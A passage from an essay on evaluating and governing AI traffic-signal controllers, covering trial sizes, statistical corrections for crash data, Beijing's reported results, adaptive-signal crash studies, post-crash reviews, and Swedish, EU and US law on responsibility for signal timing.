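
Suppose a city runs the new controller at some junctions and keeps the old one at others, with the same number of junction-years in each group. If the new controller multiplies the rate of deaths by r, the number of deaths the comparison group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, known as its power. For a 30% fall, r is 0.7 and n is about 150. At 0.02 deaths per junction each year, 150 deaths would take 7,500 junction-years, and the group with the new controller needs the same number. A city with 500 junctions in each group would have to run the trial for fifteen years.

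Detecting a 30% rise is even harder and requires about 200 deaths in the comparison group. A new controller could therefore cause considerably more deaths than the one it replaced, and no city could prove it from its own records.

The trial can be smaller if it counts more frequent events. The table is based on 7.5 serious injuries for every death, an invented rate of two injury crashes per junction each year, and the ten pedestrian conflicts a day from the earlier example.

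| What the trial counts | Events per junction each year | Junction-years in each group for a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.02 | 7,500 |
| Deaths and serious injuries | 0.17 | 880 |
| All injury crashes | 2 | 75 |
| Conflicts between cars and pedestrians | 3,650 | 0.04, or 15 days |

These are minimum sizes, because crashes vary more between junctions than the formula assumes and conflicts cluster at busy times. The programme in Doha, which changed 117 junctions, would need about 64 years to detect a 30% fall in deaths at a rate of 0.02, but it could compare conflicts within weeks. A sensible trial therefore uses conflicts as interim evidence, compares injury crashes after a year or two, and compares deaths only when many cities pool their records.

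Tingvall and Haworth proposed rating roads on their roadsides, lane separation, intersections and protection for pedestrians, with the highest rating for roads that meet the speeds in their table. They offered this as an alternative to finding problems through accidents. An authority could refuse to approve any controller at a junction with a low rating, however well the controller performed in a trial.

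### Why before-and-after figures mislead

Cities usually install new signals where crashes have been frequent, and some of those places have just had a bad year. Among 1,000 identical junctions that average two injury crashes a year each, about 53 will have five or more in a given year by chance alone, with an average of 5.4. Even if the city installs new signals at those 53 and they have no effect, the average will drop to about two the next year, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. The city could then report a 63% fall in injury crashes at those junctions.

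The standard correction, known as the empirical Bayes method, estimates how many crashes a junction would have had without the change. It combines the junction's own record x with the number μ that similar junctions would have over the same period:

expected crashes = w·μ + (1 − w)·x, where w = 1/(1 + kμ)

The number k measures how much similar junctions differ. Suppose a junction had 15 crashes in the three years before the change, while similar ones averaged 6, and k is 0.5. Then w is 0.25 and the expected number is 12.75. If the junction has 10 crashes in the three years after the change, the raw fall is 33%, but the corrected fall is 22%. Researchers also adjust the expected number for changes in traffic, and use untreated junctions to allow for trends such as safer cars.

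The accuracy of the correction depends on the quality of the data on similar junctions. Choosing the sites at random is better. A city that can afford 50 new controllers can list 100 suitable junctions and draw lots to decide which ones get them. This costs almost nothing and removes regression to the mean from the comparison between junctions with and without the new controllers.

Because the controller is software, the city can also switch the same junction between the old and new controllers from week to week in random order and compare conflicts and delay, which would be impossible with a roundabout. The geometry and most of the road users stay the same. This design is weak at measuring slow changes in behaviour, because pedestrians who learn over months that the wait is long will still act on that expectation in the weeks when it is short.

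### No deaths at Beijing's key junctions

In July 2026, Beijing's news radio station, 北京新闻广播, published an item headlined *北京AI大模型管理红绿灯，上半年重点路口零亡人事故* (2026), or "Large AI models manage Beijing's traffic lights, no fatal accidents at key junctions in the first half of the year". A reader could easily conclude from this headline that the AI had prevented deaths.

The fuller account in the city newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报), *北京交通综治半年“成绩单”发布 重点路口非机动车头盔佩戴率达95%* (2026), does not support that. In a passage about managing electric bicycles, it reports that 100 key junctions had zero deaths, that 95% of riders there wore helmets, and that the city added 120 automatic enforcement devices. The AI signals appear in a separate article on the same page and cover 13 junctions in one part of Haidian district. Beijing Daily does not say whether any of the 13 are among the 100.

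The figure would be weak evidence even if the AI had run all 100 junctions. Half a year at 100 junctions is 50 junction-years. At a rate of 0.02 deaths per junction per year, one death would be expected in that time, with a 37% chance of no deaths. Zero deaths over 50 junction-years is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06, three times as high. For the 13 junctions with AI signals, the chance of a half-year without a death is 88% at the 0.02 rate.

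Key junctions may well be more dangerous than average. If their earlier rate was 0.06, three deaths would be expected in a half-year, and having none would be fairly surprising. Something might have improved in that case, but the helmets and the enforcement would be at least as likely a cause as the signals.

Beijing Daily does report a fall in accidents, but at a junction that was rebuilt. At Changchunjie in Xicheng district, the authorities removed a contraflow lane, widened the cycle lane and improved the signals for left turns. Accidents fell by 30% and violations by 23%. The fall in accidents could still be chance, because a junction that averages ten accidents a year will have seven or fewer in more than one year in five without any change.

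### What cities report about their AI signals

In 2022, Chen and colleagues knew of no city that had installed a traffic signal trained by reinforcement learning. Several cities now advertise AI signals, but their public descriptions often don't make clear how much of the timing comes from training.

| Place | Extent | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Haidian, Beijing | 19 junctions, results for 13 | Speed up 21%, congestion index down 19% |
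| Chaoyang, Beijing | 62 junctions | Delay down 15% or more at the main junctions, stops on main roads down 25% |
| Pittsburgh | Pilot | Travel time down 25%, waiting down 40%, emissions down more than 20% |

The Haidian results are from an earlier Beijing Daily article, *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026). The system generates about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and adds 1 to 15 seconds of green when a junction is congested. It also reconstructs the path of every vehicle and pedestrian in three dimensions, partly so that the police can follow a driver from camera to camera after an illegal U-turn. Engineers need these paths to calculate time to collision and post-encroachment time. The city could probably publish conflict counts for these junctions with little extra equipment, but the article gives only speed and congestion figures.

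In Chaoyang, a driver on a round trip along Chaoyang Road outside rush hour passes 58 signals and now stops 7 or 8 times, down from 18 or 19, according to *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), also in Beijing Daily. The system looks for more than 30 types of traffic event, of which the newspaper mentions congestion and queues that spill back into the junction behind. A green wave can also calm traffic, as on New York's Third Avenue, but that depends on the speed the engineers set it for, which Beijing Daily doesn't give.

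Press coverage has also mostly judged success by how well traffic flows. The national newspaper People's Daily, in *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明（唠“科”）* (2026), opens its account of the Beijing pilot by describing runs of green lights and fewer pointless reds. A comment in The Beijing News, *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), praises the gain in efficiency and calls for a plan to let people take over if sensors or networks fail, which it says could cause widespread traffic chaos.

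Mirjalili, who gives the Pittsburgh figures, reports that the City of Moreton Bay in Queensland planned to trial AI signals at one suburban junction later in 2026, which would be Australia's first such trial. At 0.02 deaths a year, a single junction would have to run for 50 years to produce one expected death, so the trial can't measure the signals' effect on deaths. It could still measure conflicts, crossings on red and pedestrian waiting times.

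### Crash studies of adaptive signals

Older adaptive systems have been on the street long enough to have crash records, and three American studies give a fair picture of them.

- Ma, Fontaine and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Crash Modification Factors for an Adaptive Traffic-Signal Control System*, studied 47 junctions in Virginia. All crashes together fell by 17%, but the change in crashes with deaths or injuries was too small to distinguish from chance.
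- Khattak, Magalotti and Fontaine (2018), in *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology using the Empirical Bayes method*, found a fall of 13% in all crashes at 41 junctions in Pennsylvania, and a fall of 36% in crashes with deaths or injuries.
- Fink, Kwigizile and Oh (2016), in *Quantifying the impact of adaptive traffic control systems on crash frequency and severity*, looked at SCATS in Oakland County, Michigan. Right-angle crashes fell by up to 19%. Minor injuries rose, and the most serious injuries and deaths did not fall significantly.

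The first two studies used the empirical Bayes correction, so regression to the mean should not explain their results. Together they suggest that adaptive timing modestly reduces crashes, probably because fewer drivers have to stop, but they do not show that it prevents deaths. Agencies that install an adaptive system often also improve the detectors and review the old timings, and either change could account for part of the benefit.

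The Pennsylvania study is the most relevant to learned controllers because it included Surtrac, the Pittsburgh system in the table. Surtrac plans its green lights to reduce delay, but its designers treat the safety limits as fixed inputs, as Chen and colleagues describe. Its record is encouraging for controllers that minimise delay within limits set by engineers. The collisions in the SafeLight tests suggest that this record may not apply to controllers that can also choose permitted turns or reorder the phases.

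### Who chooses the number

In practice, a programmer at the supplier may decide what a controller's score contains. A city's contract might ask for a 15% cut in delay and compliance with the signal manual, and the programmer then picks weights that achieve this. Those weights may in effect set how many hours of delay equal a death, though nobody at the city has decided that.

Mirjalili argues that cities should settle their public goals before they choose the technology. His example is a school junction at 8:30 a.m., where cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children on foot are waiting. Whether the children or the cars go first is a political question, and a council can answer it without knowing anything about neural networks.

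Under Vision Zero's division of responsibility, the city and its supplier are both system designers. That makes it important to record who decided what. A city could publish a page for each junction containing:

- the phases the controller may use, and the speeds that justify any permitted turn;
- the minimum greens, crossing times and clearance times;
- the score in full, with its weights or limits;
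- the exchange rate that the weights or limits imply, in hours of delay per death or serious injury;
- the name of the official who approved them, and the date.

Publishing the weights used in the score would reveal little about the trained network or the software, which are the valuable parts of the system, so a supplier's objection that the score is a trade secret would be fairly weak. Publishing the exchange rate between casualties and delay is harder politically. A councillor who approves a document equating one casualty with 406,000 hours of delay can expect press coverage of it after the next death. But the same rate applies whether or not it is published, and publishing it gives residents the chance to challenge it.

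### Reviewing a death

In *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) write that the policy takes effect only when people apply it systematically and treat every serious accident as a failure that must not happen again. Applying this to a signal means following the second ethical rule routinely.

Suppose that a driver turning right kills a 70-year-old woman on a crossing of the Kuwaiti arterial at 9 p.m. The city first copies the controller's software, its settings and its logs, so that nobody can lose or overwrite them. It then removes the danger for the time being, for instance by going back to a fixed plan with a red arrow for right turns. The investigators can now work through several questions:

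1. What did each lamp show, and for how many seconds had it shown it?
2. Did the sensors detect the woman, and did the controller receive her request to cross?
3. What did the controller ask for, and did the cabinet or a filter change it?
4. How long had she waited, and how much crossing time did she get?
5. How fast was the car, and would she probably have survived at 20 km/h?
6. How often had cars and pedestrians come close to colliding there in the previous months?
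7. Which other junctions use the same phase, the same settings or the same software?

For the third question, the engineers can replay the recorded data through the saved software. They can also change one input at a time, for example by adding the pedestrian that a camera missed, and see whether the decision changes. This is not possible when a person made the important decision. These tests do not explain how the network produced its output, but the city mainly needs to know which situations led to a dangerous one.

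The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the camera missed the pedestrian, the city can install a second sensor and, until then, give the full crossing time in every cycle. If the signal allowed the car to turn while she crossed, engineers can stop it from allowing both at once. If the driver ignored a red arrow, the timing may already have been as good as possible, and the remedy is a tighter corner or a raised crossing.

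Raising the weight on safety may not change what the controller does, though it is the most tempting response because it changes only one number. At the invented junction, protecting the left turns prevents 0.06 casualties a year and adds six seconds of delay. With the weight of 32 that follows from American federal values, the controller permits the turns. Suppose someone dies in a left-turn crash and the engineers double their estimate of the extra risk to 0.12. The risk now counts for 3.8 points in the score, and the delay from protection still counts for 6, so the controller would still permit the turn after retraining. A tighter limit on risk would probably change the controller's behaviour, but it might do so by reducing risk somewhere else. Of these changes, only removing the permitted turn is certain to prevent a repeat of the crash.

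Any retraining produces a new controller, which can behave differently in situations unrelated to the death. The city should therefore repeat the earlier tests and permanently add the fatal situation to them. Over the years, this would build up a collection of cases that every new version has to handle safely.

The review workload is manageable. In a city with 450 signalised junctions, about as many as Doha controls, the rates used above give 9 deaths and 68 serious injuries a year, or about three reviews every two weeks. A correction to shared software can reach all 450 junctions within a day, faster than any programme of building works could. A mistake in the correction would spread just as fast, so it is safer to start with a few junctions unless the danger is acute.

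Chen and colleagues point out that crash reviews happen only after people have been hurt, and that crash reports can be biased by severity or conditions. Reviewing the most serious near misses in the same way would partly reduce the need to wait for injuries. Chen and colleagues also call for more work on accountability for learned signals.

### Whether Swedish law binds the designers

Sweden has never turned the designers' ultimate responsibility into a general legal duty, although an official inquiry proposed legislation on it in 2000. The government set up a road traffic inspectorate in 2003 to monitor system designers and press them to improve, and moved its work into the new Swedish Transport Agency in 2009. Road users who break the rules still face fines and prison, but Vision Zero itself creates no corresponding liability for an engineer when someone is killed at a junction they designed.

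Some narrower duties exist. A 2010 Swedish law, which implements an EU directive on road infrastructure, requires safety audits and inspections on the country's most important roads, but it does not cover most ordinary city junctions. Sweden has also investigated every fatal road crash in depth since 1997. This is a serious attempt to follow the second ethical rule, though nobody studies each of the far more numerous serious injuries in the same detail.

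Authorities and companies can adopt ISO 39001, an international standard for managing road safety to which *The Vision Zero Handbook* devotes a chapter. They must then investigate the deaths and serious injuries connected with their work and correct the causes. If a city wrote the standard into its contract with a supplier of signal software, this duty would be enforceable in court, even though Vision Zero itself is not.

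### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI meant to serve as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

It is uncertain whether a learned signal controller fits the definition. The second part seems to cover it, since a controller that gave too little crossing time could get somebody killed. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or equipment and that the infrastructure does not need to function, such as water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls. An optimiser that divides up green time looks more like part of normal operation. A supplier could also argue that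 the timers and the conflict monitor would contain any failure.

That argument works for failures, but it overlooks the harm a controller can do while working perfectly. A controller that chooses between permitted and protected turns affects the risk of death in every cycle. It would be reasonable to treat it as high-risk, and to treat a controller that only adjusts green times within strict limits as borderline. The clearest high-risk case is software that predicts when a driver will run a red light and extends the all-red interval, because its only purpose is to protect people.

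The duties for a high-risk system would suit Vision Zero quite well in some respects. The supplier has to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. The supplier must report a death to the authorities as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused it, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. It must then investigate and correct the cause. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A city that wants to make the junction safe within the hour should therefore first save a complete copy of the system.

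The Act is much weaker in another respect, because it requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but does not forbid accepting risk in return for shorter journeys. A supplier could meet every duty with a controller that trades lives for shorter journeys at a documented rate. The Act also lets suppliers assess most such systems themselves, with no outside body checking the result.

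These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as road traffic, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, European cities can install learned signals without following these duties, though they still have to meet national rules on signals. Suppliers face a change sooner, because a revised EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the supplier was careless, only that the software was defective and caused the harm.

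### The position in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal category for AI in traffic signals. The main rules are in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, which each state adopts, sometimes with changes. Wisconsin adopts it by statute, and the manual covers signal operation on all streets open to public travel there, according to Wisconsin DOT. The lights a learned controller produces must comply with the manual, but these rules don't require a city to test how the software sets them.

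The Federal Highway Administration's manual (FHWA, 2023) does not rank safety above movement. Its objectives list safety, inclusion and mobility together, and efficiency separately. California's version requires signal design and operation to take account of the needs of all kinds of traffic, "including access and safety", according to Roundabout Tech's *Design Features of Traffic Control Signals*. An engineer can take safety into account and still favour shorter queues. Chen and colleagues describe the American rules as scattershot, with much of the detail left to states and engineering judgement.

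After a death, the question of responsibility usually reaches the courts as a claim for compensation, and state laws differ. New York's highest court ruled on signal timing in *Weiss v. Fote* in 1960. People injured in a crash in Buffalo argued that the junction's four-second clearance interval was too short. The court rejected the claim against the city, holding that a jury should not second-guess officials who had studied the traffic and had a reasonable basis for their choice.

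That protection depends on the study. In *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016), a speeding driver hit a boy on a bicycle on a wide Brooklyn street where residents had complained about speeding for years. The same court upheld a verdict finding the city 40% responsible, because it had never properly studied whether to slow the traffic there.

If a city bought a learned controller without asking what went into its score, it would have trouble showing that anyone had studied the choice. It would probably be protected from liability if it had tested the controller, set the limits itself and written down its reasons, even if it gave delay more weight than Vision Zero allows.
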